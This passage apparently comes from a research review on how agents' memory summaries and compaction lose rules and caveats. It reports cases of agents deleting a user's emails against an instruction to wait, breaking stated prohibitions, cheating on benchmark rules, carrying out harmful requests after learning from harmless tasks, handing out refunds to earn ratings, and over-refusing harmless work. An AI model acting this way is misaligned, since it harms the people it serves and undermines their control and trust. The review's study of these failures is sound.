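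Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 revise customer-service workflows to handle harder tasks, with and without instructions to preserve key features of the original workflow. The instructions raised success on the original, simple tasks from 41.8% to 52.8%, and on the harder tasks from 23.9% to 33.4%. Repeated revision can add too many precautions as well as remove them. Without the instructions, the workflows grew longer and accumulated so many checks that they sometimes rejected valid actions.

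Overwriting can't fully explain the losses either, because mixing task types in each batch led to worse results. If lessons from new tasks were erasing lessons from old ones, mixing should have protected the old lessons.

A better test of drift would start with memories for very different tasks and have a model rewrite them many times without new episodes. If the drift explanation is right, the memories should become more alike, and unusual conditions should disappear before familiar ones. Evidence against drift would be memories that stayed distinct, or familiar and unusual conditions disappearing equally often. In the cache example, general advice to check for a backup might survive because it is common, while the fact that this server's backup reads from the cache directory would be among the first details to disappear.

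## Prohibitions and standing instructions that summaries drop

Consolidation rewrites an agent's memory between tasks. Compaction, which replaces the working history with a summary, does something similar during a single long task. If *H* is the history and *C* the model that writes the summary, the agent's new context is

$$\hat{H} = C(H)$$

At the next compaction, the model summarizes this summary together with the newer steps. As in consolidation, a rule from the start of the task can appear in the second summary only if the first summary included it.

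A compaction summary has to help the agent finish the current task, so it includes file names and half-finished steps that a lesson would leave out. It also replaces the history, whereas a system can store a lesson beside the episode it came from. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a prediction of what the agent will need, which the system can't check once the history is gone. In the paper's coding and web-browsing tests, omissions accounted for about 90% of the failures that compaction caused. In one of the remaining failures, the agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and keep them in another. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function "from everywhere", and the agent broke the program.

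Compaction is still useful evidence about lessons, because in both cases a model decides what to keep from a longer record in order to make progress. Compaction is also easier to test, since a researcher can state a rule outright and check whether the summary keeps it, whereas the conditions of a lesson may never appear in the record. The comparison is limited, though, because a summary may have to cover far more material than a lesson from one short episode, and because a reader can sometimes supply a lesson's missing condition from general knowledge but can't guess a user's arbitrary rule.

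### An instruction to wait

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, let the agent OpenClaw work on her email. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Yue said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". It deleted hundreds of emails before Yue shut it down from the computer it ran on, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

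Yue's diagnosis explains why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after she sent several messages telling it to stop, because those messages came later. Yue also said she had earlier removed instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files and might have missed one. Afterwards, the agent told her it had saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must show the plan and get approval before acting.

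In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in 100 sessions with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent had to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not delete anything until told to. After compaction, a scripted message prompted it to continue but did not approve any deletions. The agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did afterwards in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

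The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 sessions without the rule (37%). This comparison is more informative than comparing behavior before and after compaction, because all 100 sessions had been compacted.

When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. This may be because a summary can change the task as well as drop the rule. In one session, the summary turned the request for suggestions into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

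### How often rules survive

Wang and colleagues also placed 15 different rules and preferences in histories, most of them about 100,000 tokens long. The compaction methods they tested preserved 17% on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4 mini preserved 98% in one setting and 6.7% in another.

Some of the histories were artificial. In the hardest set, each history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a model might reasonably have decided that a rule from the first conversation no longer applied. But no method preserved more than 28.6% of the 126 constraints that came from real reports of software problems, either.

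Rules about how to reach an answer or carry out an action survived least often. Emphasis helped a little, and with one summarizer, introducing a rule as an important constraint raised its survival rate from 24% to 38%. The length of the history mattered more. In transcripts of agents using tools, about 90% of rules survived when the history was only 10,000 tokens long. A lesson from one short episode may therefore be less likely to lose a stated rule than these averages suggest.

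### Missing rules and steady scores

Most of those summarizers were small open models. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested stronger ones on tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent has to write its own version of a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. It may not copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original or derive the new program from it. These rules appeared once, in the first message. The instructions for writing summaries asked for constraints that should persist.

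Even so, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. The number omitted varied greatly between models.

| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

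The increase over successive summaries may partly reflect the mix of models. When compaction began at 160,000 tokens, GPT-5.3-Codex went through about 28 compactions per run across the benchmarks, compared with 5 for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3-Codex, which dropped the most rules, therefore probably wrote most of the late summaries.

Some agents broke the rules, but they started cheating before the first compaction, so the loss of rules from summaries can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat that rule in a summary. Cheating could therefore have caused some of the losses.

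Task scores gave little sign of the problem. Changing the length at which compaction began, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, made almost no difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, although one of the three benchmarks was too noisy to be conclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex, with a window of 400,000 tokens, was more sensitive. On a benchmark in which agents reproduce research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction began at 260,000 tokens or later.

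Salle and colleagues attribute this to the benchmarks having a fixed goal and letting the agent save its work in files. After compaction, the agent can reread the files to recover most of what the summary omitted, but not a rule that existed only in the conversation.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) independently support the part about files. They took 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its attempts and had each of twelve models compress the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then had to finish the task within the number of steps the original run had needed. It succeeded in 56.7% of cases on average, and in 68.5% with the best summarizer, Claude Opus 5. The severe compression and the step limit may be why compaction did much more damage here than in Salle and colleagues' tests.

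How much compaction hurt the agent depended on where its progress was stored. In web searches, the findings were mostly in the history, and success was 52.9% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the task but 34.6% when it came at three quarters. In coding, where the work was in files, success rose from 64.0% to 86.1% between the same two points. An agent that picked up the files at the three-quarter point without a summary solved 71.9% of the coding tasks. The software always carried the original task instruction forward word for word, so these figures measure the effect of losing progress rather than rules.

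### What to build and what to leave alone

An omission often doesn't lower the score because the agent can reread files, but that doesn't explain why a model would omit a rule and keep something else. Salle and colleagues looked for a pattern in what gets omitted, using 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary preserved each one.

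The summaries preserved 81% of the instructions overall, far more than in Wang and colleagues' tests. They lost 6.2% of the requirements for features, but about six times that share of the instructions about how to work (35.9%) and what to leave alone (36.8%). The exact figures are uncertain, because a judge from a different model family put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%. The researchers didn't measure whether the agents then broke the instructions they had lost.

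Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs in order to continue. An unbuilt feature is part of the remaining work, while a prohibition is needed only to do that work correctly. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, add that summaries naturally describe progress in positive terms, as what the agent has done, what remains and what comes next. Obeying a prohibition also produces no event to summarize, just as Winston's first arch had no contact between its uprights for the program to record.

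### From a missing rule to a violation

A missing rule matters only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models and nine rules. In each episode, the agent received a rule, worked on other things, and later got a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. No model broke the rule with the full history in context. After an ordinary compaction, the agents broke it in 30% of episodes. The rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5.

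Three other models judged whether the rule was still present in 81 episodes with compaction. By majority vote, it was present in 18, and none of those ended in a violation. Of the 63 episodes without the rule, 40% ended in a violation. With only 18 episodes, a true violation rate of 15% would still produce no violations about 5% of the time. But in a direct test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of episodes when it received a summary that omitted it, and in none after Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

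Chen also had models continue from each other's summaries, which separates the writer's effect from the reader's, unlike Nakayashiki's experiment on lessons. With summaries by GLM-5.1, each of the three agents tested broke the rules in 7–13% of episodes. With summaries by DeepSeek, the rates were 33–93%, and GLM-5.1 itself reached 53%, so its good record had depended mainly on how it wrote summaries. As Chen reduced the summary limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

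Five of the nine rules were local policies, such as not emailing anyone outside the company or making purchases above $100. The other four were norms that models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number. Compaction raised violations of the local policies by 50 percentage points and of the general norms by only 6. When a summary omits a general norm, a model can fall back on its training, although lessons from harmless tasks can weaken its refusals too. Its training doesn't cover local details such as one company's spending limit or which directory one server's backup reads.

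The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule came from. In a smaller test with three models and the five local policies, compaction did not raise violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the software left intact. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule came from the user and by 45 when it came from a memory entry. Saving a rule to memory, as Yue's agent reported doing, may therefore not be enough if the software loads it into the part of the context that it later summarizes.

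Ying and colleagues removed the rules themselves to measure what happens next. Their agents worked in simulated workplaces. In one task, the agent could prepare to restore an earlier version of a company's software, but it had to wait for approval before going ahead. Across ten kinds of work and five models, agents took forbidden actions in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 runs with them. In four of the ten where violations were especially common, the researchers compared three versions of the history, with 100 runs each:

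| What the agent could read | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary with the rules | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | 87% |

So shortening the history did no harm as long as the rules stayed in. The 87% is the violation rate when a rule is missing, in tasks chosen because violations were common. It isn't an estimate of how often summaries drop rules, because the researchers deliberately caused every omission.

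Another experiment varied whether agents could take the forbidden action. When it was available, agents took it in 55% of runs without the rules and still took it in 9% of runs with the rules in view. Removing access to the action prevented the damage, whatever the summary had left out.

### Copying rules past the summary

The simplest remedy is to keep rules out of the summarizer's hands. The software stores them in a separate list *S* and attaches the list, unchanged, to every new summary:

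$$\hat{H} = C(H) \oplus S$$

Chen's version added about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% for all seven models. The agents still completed 99% of similar requests that the rules allowed, compared with 90% when they had the rule in the full history.

Chen's rules were already known, but in ordinary use a person or system has to find them first. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message and add any rule to the list, which captured 90–95% of the rules. They then asked the agent to choose between an action that followed a rule and one that broke it. The agent chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93–96% of the time with the list added, close to the result when the researchers placed the rule directly before the question.

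An agent can still disobey a rule that is in its context, as the inbox experiment showed. Rules also expire. If the software can only add rules to the list, a rule against deleting emails could remain there after the user has approved the deletions, so the software also needs a way to remove rules.

The method also works only for rules that someone has stated. Chen notes that it doesn't cover implicit constraints, and Wang and colleagues' extractor reads only what the user writes. In the cache example, the user asked for free disk space and never mentioned backups. The agent discovered that no backup was running, so the software would have no rule to copy.

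## Caution that successful episodes never record

Some cautions never appear in an episode, so no writer could copy them into a lesson. In the cache example, the agent checked for a backup and the lesson left the check out. That is deletion, because the caution was in the episode and the writer dropped it. Suppose instead that the agent had worked on a server with no backup software, where it had no reason to check. Its lesson might contain the same nine words, but the cause would be absence, because the episode gave no occasion for caution. If *C* is a caution that a later task needs, *E* the episode and *L* the lesson, then

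$$\text{deletion: } C \in E,\; C \notin L \qquad\qquad \text{absence: } C \notin E,\; C \notin L$$

Episodes must often lack a caution that the agent will later need, since a hazard present in 1 task in 100 will be absent from fifty episodes about 60% of the time. A better writer or a copy of the trajectory can restore a caution that was deleted from a lesson, but neither can supply one that the episode never contained. For those missing cautions, the agent has to rely on what its model learned in training, which includes refusing harmful requests. Several experiments have tested whether lessons from harmless tasks weaken those refusals.

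### Harmless tasks, then harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents learn only from harmless tasks and then gave them harmful requests. They used Agent Workflow Memory, with routines fixed in advance, and ReasoningBank, which kept adding lessons as the agent worked. The web agents learned from WebArena and the household agents from 269 safe chores in the SafeAgentBench simulation.

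The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that agents carried out without memory and with Agent Workflow Memory. BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks for web browsers, the web part of Agent-SafetyBench has 657 risky cases, and SafeAgentBench has 269 hazardous household requests.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
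| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by an average of 12 percentage points on BrowserART, 3 on Agent-SafetyBench and 8 on SafeAgentBench. Some of the individual rises could be due to chance, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's on BrowserART, which amounts to six requests. But it is very unlikely that all 21 would rise by chance.

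With ReasoningBank, the rates rose early, and no model returned to its original level. In a run of more than 800 steps with Qwen3-32B, the rate on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%. Showing the agent more lessons at once also made it less safe. Agents normally received three lessons. In the household tasks, an agent using Qwen3-14B carried out more hazardous requests with seven or nine lessons than with one or three.

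### Lamps, candles and longer prompts

A longer prompt can change a model's behavior regardless of what the prompt contains. To test this, Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and lengthened the standing instructions by the same amount, mostly by restating them. Across five models, the average rate on BrowserART was 41.2% without memory, 53.4% with ReasoningBank's lessons and 42.6% with the longer instructions. On SafeAgentBench, the corresponding rates were 23.3%, 29.9% and 22.7%.

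So length alone doesn't explain the rise. But repeating the instructions may make an agent follow them more closely, and this control can't show whether the advice in the lessons mattered or whether any lessons would have had the same effect.

In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are written procedures for an agent to reuse. They took most of the skills from successful harmless tasks. They then gave five fairly small models harmful requests from SafeAgentBench, AgentHarm (tasks with online tools) and LPS-Bench (longer tasks on a computer), and included a control with unrelated text. They counted a run as unsafe if the agent took any action that broke the benchmark's safety rules, even if it never finished the task.

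| What the agent read | Unsafe runs, average (%) |
|---|---|
| No skills | 43.1 |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 39.1 |
| Random skills from the same collection | 43.4 |
| Skills that matched the request | 53.4 |

Random skills made no difference on average, so the harm came from skills that were relevant to the request. Those skills also raised success on harmless tasks by 10.3 points, the same as the rise in unsafe runs. In a separate experiment, 100 rounds of refining the skills on harmless tasks raised success by another 9.6 points and unsafe runs by another 4.9.

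To find out how lessons led to harm, Zhao and colleagues had three annotators examine cases in which an agent behaved safely without lessons and unsafely with them. The annotators chose one main cause for each case:

- **Sensitive execution:** the lesson recommended an action that is usually harmless but was dangerous here.
- **Standard execution:** the lesson supplied a generic procedure, such as opening something and then placing an object in it.
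- **Format recovery:** the lesson helped the agent structure its output correctly, so it could complete a task that formatting errors had blocked.

For GPT-4o, the shares were 45%, 50% and 5% on BrowserART, and 53%, 21% and 26% on SafeAgentBench. Format recovery accounted for 18–39% of the household cases, depending on the model. In those cases, the agent without lessons had been incompetent rather than cautious.

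In one case of sensitive execution, the agent was asked to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. It cited a lesson on the need to "identify and activate key components such as lighting" as a reason to light the candle, then planned to put the burning candle in the cabinet. In a case of standard execution, it used a lesson about carrying out tasks as a sequence of steps to plan how to break a window.

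The first lesson came from harmless chores. Switching on a lamp needs no fire warning, and there is no sign that the lesson's writer deleted one. The wording may have lost some context, since "key components" covers candles as well as lamps. But the same model had behaved safely without the lessons, and its own caution failed when it used them.

### Stored refusals

Agents in ordinary use also receive harmful requests, and memories of refusing them could supply the missing caution. Zhao and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the harmless ones and controlled what the agent remembered about them. Memories of carrying out harmful tasks made the agent less safe. Memories of refusals, alone or mixed with memories of carrying out harmful tasks, kept harmful compliance down, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. In the household tests, the agent with mixed memories was safer than with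 memories of executions alone and completed more harmless tasks than with memories of refusals alone.

The researchers interpret the lost successes as over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. They are probably right, but they measured task completion, and an agent can fail a task without refusing it.

A lesson about caution can also be too broad. If an agent learns from the candle in the cabinet that it should not light candles, it will refuse to light one for a dinner table. Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in notes about feedback. Users described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had missed errors. Claude models wrote notes about what these users wanted. With these notes, four of the five models claimed to find flaws in 46–65% of sound arguments, up from at most 4% without memory.

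One response is to write narrower lessons about caution. Under the memory instructions in *SafeCoEvo* (2026), a lesson should state the condition that determines whether the agent should proceed or stop, rather than encourage either in general.

Another approach is to keep caution out of memory. Zhang and colleagues added a separate checker that could block any action before the agent took it. For a Qwen3-30B agent with skills, unsafe runs fell from 86.7% to 44.0% on SafeAgentBench, from 30.7% to 6.9% on AgentHarm and from 66.2% to 20.0% on LPS-Bench. Success on harmless tasks fell by 3 to 8 points but stayed higher than with neither skills nor a checker.

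### Refunds that nobody requested

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a larger drop in refusals. Their coding agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds on 50 ordinary software problems and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, taken from the RedCode-Gen benchmark. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the rate at which it produced malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded.

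Fixing bugs gives an agent no occasion to refuse, so refusals seem to have dropped because the memories contain no examples of refusing. But the prompt with memory also told the agent to learn from earlier successes and use their strategies, which may have caused part of the drop. The researchers did not test that instruction with unrelated strategies. When they told the agent to treat its memories only as references and decide independently, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9%.

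The same paper describes a customer service agent that learned to offer refunds. Over 100 rounds, simulated customers described a problem or asked about a policy, but were told not to ask for a refund. After each reply, a model playing the customer rated the agent, and the rating went into the agent's memory.

The researchers tested the agent on ten questions after every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its unsafe answers suddenly increased. The logs show that it had recently given a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that this taught the agent to associate refunds with high ratings. The timing supports their explanation, but the evidence comes from one run with ten questions per test.

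The memory also gave the agent a success rate for each type of action:

$$\hat{P}(\text{success} \mid a) = \frac{\text{past uses of } a \text{ that earned a high rating}}{\text{past uses of } a}$$

This rate combines all requests, so a refund for a book with torn pages counts the same as a refund for someone who only asked about exchanges. The record included the original requests, so leaving them out of the rate is a form of deletion, although the agent also saw some past cases in full.

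The rate also leaves out what refunds are for and what limits them. A shop gives refunds to make up for faulty goods or poor service, and each one costs it money. Customers may welcome a refund whether or not they are owed one, so a high rating doesn't show that the refund was justified. Because the ratings never measured the purpose or limits of refunds, even a careful summary of the ratings couldn't recover them.

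A missing reminder can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because its prompt still told it to balance customers' needs with company policies. The printed prompt didn't include a refund policy, though, so the agent had a precise record of what pleased customers but only a general instruction about company policies.

Shao and colleagues also wrote memories by hand, each with three successes and three failures, for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Seven models given these memories responded inappropriately in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so without memory. In one case, an agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing, advice that had earned high ratings from earlier patients. The researchers designed these memories to mislead, and the prompt in the printed example defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The results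 show that a misleading record of ratings can lead to inappropriate responses, but they don't measure how often agents build such a record.

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a more general version of this problem in their survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*. A system that keeps whatever succeeded locally can leave out constraints and counterexamples. They present this as a possible mechanism and do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict.

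### Memories written without their caveats

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents behave when caveats are already missing from their memory. It has 108 questions on subjects such as health, finance and privacy, and 83 tasks in which an agent follows a workflow with tools. Each question or task comes with a memory that mixes sound and misleading entries. Many of the misleading entries are mostly accurate but omit a caveat or draw too broad a conclusion. Each case has three rounds, and the agent's answer in each round is added to its memory.

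Nine models gave unsafe responses in about 76% of cases in the first round and 80% in the third. When simulated users praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, the rate rose from 75% to 88%. (The paper's text gives 71.6% for the first round with this feedback, but the results in its table average 75.4%.)

The researchers also ran some of the models without memory. The table shows unsafe responses in the first round, in percent.

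| Model | Questions, no memory | Questions, with memory | Workflows, no memory | Workflows, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 85.2 | 78.3 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 42.6 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.3 | 67.0 | – | – |

Memory made the answers to questions much less safe but barely affected the workflows. Even without memory, Qwen3-32B's rate on workflows rose from 78.3% in the first round to 89.2% in the third, so memory doesn't fully explain the rise between rounds. This suggests that the later tasks were harder.

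One pattern in the unsafe answers is "success-only recall", in which an agent plays down the risk of heavily leveraged investments when its memories describe gains and never mention losses. Xie and colleagues left out the caveats on purpose, so their results show how much harm a missing caveat can do but not how often a model would omit one from its own lessons.

The benchmark includes a corrected version of each misleading entry, which researchers could use to measure the effect of restoring a caveat. In this study, they instead gave agents a tool to correct entries themselves. With this tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate on questions fell from 67% to 19%. The agents also had safety instructions and web search, so the corrections may account for only part of the improvement.

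### Lessons compared with their own transcripts

If deletion causes the harm, an agent should behave more safely with the full trajectory than with the lesson drawn from it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-30B by replacing each skill with the trajectory it came from. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action.

| What the agent read | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
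|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 71.3 | 22.8 | 53.8 |
| Source trajectories | 70.7 | 24.8 | 60.0 |
| Full skills | 86.7 | 30.7 | 66.2 |
| Skills without their procedures | 67.3 | 16.8 | 58.5 |

The trajectories made little difference to safety on two of the three benchmarks, while the skills made the agent less safe on all three, so rewriting the experience added to the harm. Deleted warnings may not be the cause, because successful harmless tasks may have contained few to delete. The researchers point out that rewriting changed the abstraction, structure, wording and length all at once. Skills without their step-by-step procedures did less harm than the trajectories, so ready-made steps may matter more than missing warnings.

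Skills that experts wrote from scratch are stronger evidence that unsafe runs can increase even when no recorded caution is deleted, because these skills weren't based on any agent's episode. They raised the rate of unsafe runs by an average of 12.7 points, compared with 10.3 for skills taken from trajectories.

In the small coding chores that Liang and colleagues used, the episode did contain a caution, because the agent asked for confirmation before the user told it to stop asking. Later tasks, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account, had much higher stakes. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in less than 1% of runs. With the transcript, they skipped one in 10–60% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. With their own notes, they skipped one in 35–81%.

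A transcript leaves nothing out, so its effect must come from how the agent read it. The further increase with notes may have come from losing the original setting, a chore where little could go wrong, but notes are also shorter than transcripts and more likely to read as rules, which could also explain the increase. With Sonnet 4.6, the transcript and the note did about the same harm, at roughly 83% each, when the agent was processing a batch of decisions that someone had already reviewed.

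Stored experience can also make agents safer. *Safactory* (2026) reports that skills drawn from past interactions made an agent running on Kimi K2.5 safer on RiOSWorld, a benchmark of risky computer tasks. The effect may depend on whether the earlier episodes included risks that the agent learned to avoid.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Researchers could start with matched pairs of episodes to test whether a precaution is missing from a lesson because the model left it out or because the agent never took it. In one version of the cache task, the agent checks for a backup before deleting the directory. In the other, the server has no backup software and the agent makes no check. The same model then writes a lesson from each episode, and the researchers record whether the check appears in it.

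Agents then face full disks on servers where a backup is running. They work without memory, with the transcript, with the lesson as written, or with the lesson plus the missing words about the check, copied from the episode. A further group gets the lesson plus an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If *U* is the share of runs in which the agent ruins a backup, then for lessons that lost the check

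$$U_{\text{lesson}} - U_{\text{none}} = \underbrace{(U_{\text{lesson}} - U_{\text{restored}})}_{\text{effect of deletion}} + \underbrace{(U_{\text{restored}} - U_{\text{none}})}_{\text{remaining effect}}$$

Lessons from the episodes without a check would show how often caution is missing because the episode never contained any, rather than because the writer deleted it. Adding a warning to some of those lessons would show whether a writer can usefully supply one from general knowledge. The test should also include full disks with no backup running, to find out whether the warnings stop the agent from deleting files when deletion is safe.

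In the compaction experiment, GLM-5.1 stopped breaking a rule once the rule was back in its summary. That experiment followed the same logic, but someone had stated the rule. None of the studies of harmless experience restored a caution from a lesson's own episode. If doing so prevented most of the damage, designers should improve how agents write lessons or keep the episodes available. If it prevented little, the caution would have to come from elsewhere, such as a checker that examines each action.

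## What people lose in notes and retelling

People also leave out conditions when they write things down or retell them, and researchers have measured these losses since the 1920s. If people lose the same things without a language model, then shortening itself causes some of the loss in agents' lessons.

### A third of the lecture

In a 1972 paper on listening and note-taking, Di Vesta and Gray distinguished two functions of notes. Writing notes may help the writer remember the material (encoding), and the notes are also a record that the writer or someone else can read later (external storage). An agent that writes lessons benefits only from storage, because writing them doesn't change the model's weights.

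Students' notes are usually incomplete. *Note This* (Kiewra, Colliot and Lu, 2018), a review of research on note-taking, reports that students record about a third of a lecture's important ideas on average. They leave out details most often. In one experiment, students noted 91% of the main points, 60% of the ideas one level below them, 35% at the third level and 11% at the fourth. Conditions and exceptions tend to be at those lower levels.

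Kiewra and colleagues also describe how note-takers drop qualifiers. A lecturer might say that monsoons are likely in western coastal areas, and a student might write that monsoons occur in coastal areas, omitting the scope condition ("western") and the hedge ("likely"). In a real case, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused an energy company of misleading investors. An executive had told investors that a site could produce 100 million barrels of oil "if recent trends hold true", and one investor wrote down the figure without the condition.

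Notes are more often vague than wrong. Kiewra and colleagues report that in a 1925 study, 53% of the information in students' notes was fully correct, 45% was vague and only 2% was wrong. When an AI agent writes an overbroad lesson, the lesson is also imprecise rather than false.

Students leave things out of their notes partly because they can't write fast enough. Lecturers speak at 120 to 180 words a minute, while students write by hand at about 22, so a student can take down at most 12–18% of the words. Agents don't have this problem, because a language model has the whole record in its context window. When it leaves out a condition, the cause is more likely to be its instructions, such as ReasoningBank's limit of one to three sentences, or its own judgment of what matters.

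### Laptops and longhand

A lesson restates an episode in new words, and a well-known experiment seemed to show that rewording is better than copying. Mueller and Oppenheimer (2014), in *The Pen Is Mightier Than the Keyboard*, had 67 students watch a recorded talk of about 15 minutes and take notes on a laptop or by hand. Half an hour later, the students answered questions about the talk without rereading their notes. The laptop users had written more (an average of 310 words, compared with 173) and copied more of the speaker's phrases. The groups did equally well on factual questions, but the longhand group did better on conceptual ones.

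Mueller and Oppenheimer concluded that typing encourages students to transcribe without thinking. In a second experiment, they asked some laptop users to put the talk into their own words. The instruction didn't change how much these students copied, which stayed at about 12% of three-word sequences.

Morehead, Dunlosky and Rawson (2019), in *How Much Mightier Is the Pen than the Keyboard for Note-Taking?*, repeated the comparison twice with the same talks. The table shows the differences between the groups in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean the longhand group had the higher average.

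| Measure | Original, first experiment | Original, second experiment | Replication, first experiment | Replication, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Conceptual questions | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.35 |
| Words written | −1.43 | −1.11 | −0.44 | −0.58 |
| Phrases copied | −0.95 | −1.13 | −0.44 | −0.20 |

The differences in the notes were smaller but in the same direction. The advantage on conceptual questions did not replicate, and in the second replication the laptop group scored higher on them. That experiment also included students who took no notes, and they did not do consistently worse than the others.

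*Don't Ditch the Laptop Just Yet* (Urry, Crittle and colleagues, 2021) found a similar result with 142 students. Laptop users again wrote and copied more, but the longhand group did no better on the quiz. Combining eight similar studies gave the same result. But the question is still open. *Typed Versus Handwritten Lecture Notes and College Student Achievement* (Flanigan, Wheeler and colleagues, 2024) combined 24 studies and found an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations for handwriting. Four other analyses it lists give estimates from 0.01 to 0.25.

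Typed notes are longer than handwritten ones and closer to the speaker's words, while any benefit of handwriting for learning is small and may not exist. Even a firm result would have little bearing on agents, because in most of these comparisons the students never reread their notes. The studies therefore mainly tested encoding, the learning that happens while someone takes notes, and an agent's lessons don't serve that function.

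### Stories passed from person to person

Consolidated lessons have been rewritten many times, so a closer human parallel is a story passed from person to person. In *Remembering* (1932), the psychologist Frederic Bartlett described a method called serial reproduction, in which one person reads a text and later writes it out from memory, a second person reads that version and does the same, and so on.

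*The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reviews retelling experiments by Bartlett and later researchers. The texts people retold became much shorter and lost many details, until little more than the gist remained. People also changed them to fit what they already knew. When Bartlett's English participants retold Native American folk tales, they dropped supernatural events that made no sense to them or replaced them with familiar ones.

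Gordon Allport and Leo Postman named two parts of this process in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947). Levelling is the loss of details, and sharpening is the growing prominence of the few that remain. In their experiments, one person described a picture to someone who couldn't see it, and the description then passed from person to person. About 70% of the details disappeared in the first five or six retellings. Later retellings lost less because a short enough description is easy to repeat accurately. A nine-word lesson may be stable for the same reason, in which case later rewrites would preserve both its advice and its omission.

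In *The Hierarchical Transformation of Event Knowledge in Human Cultural Transmission* (2004), Mesoudi and Whiten had people pass descriptions of everyday events along such chains. The descriptions became steadily more abstract. For example, an account of reading a menu, ordering and paying might become "they ate at a restaurant". This happened even without instructions like ExpeL's to keep things general.

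### Why chains return to what people expect

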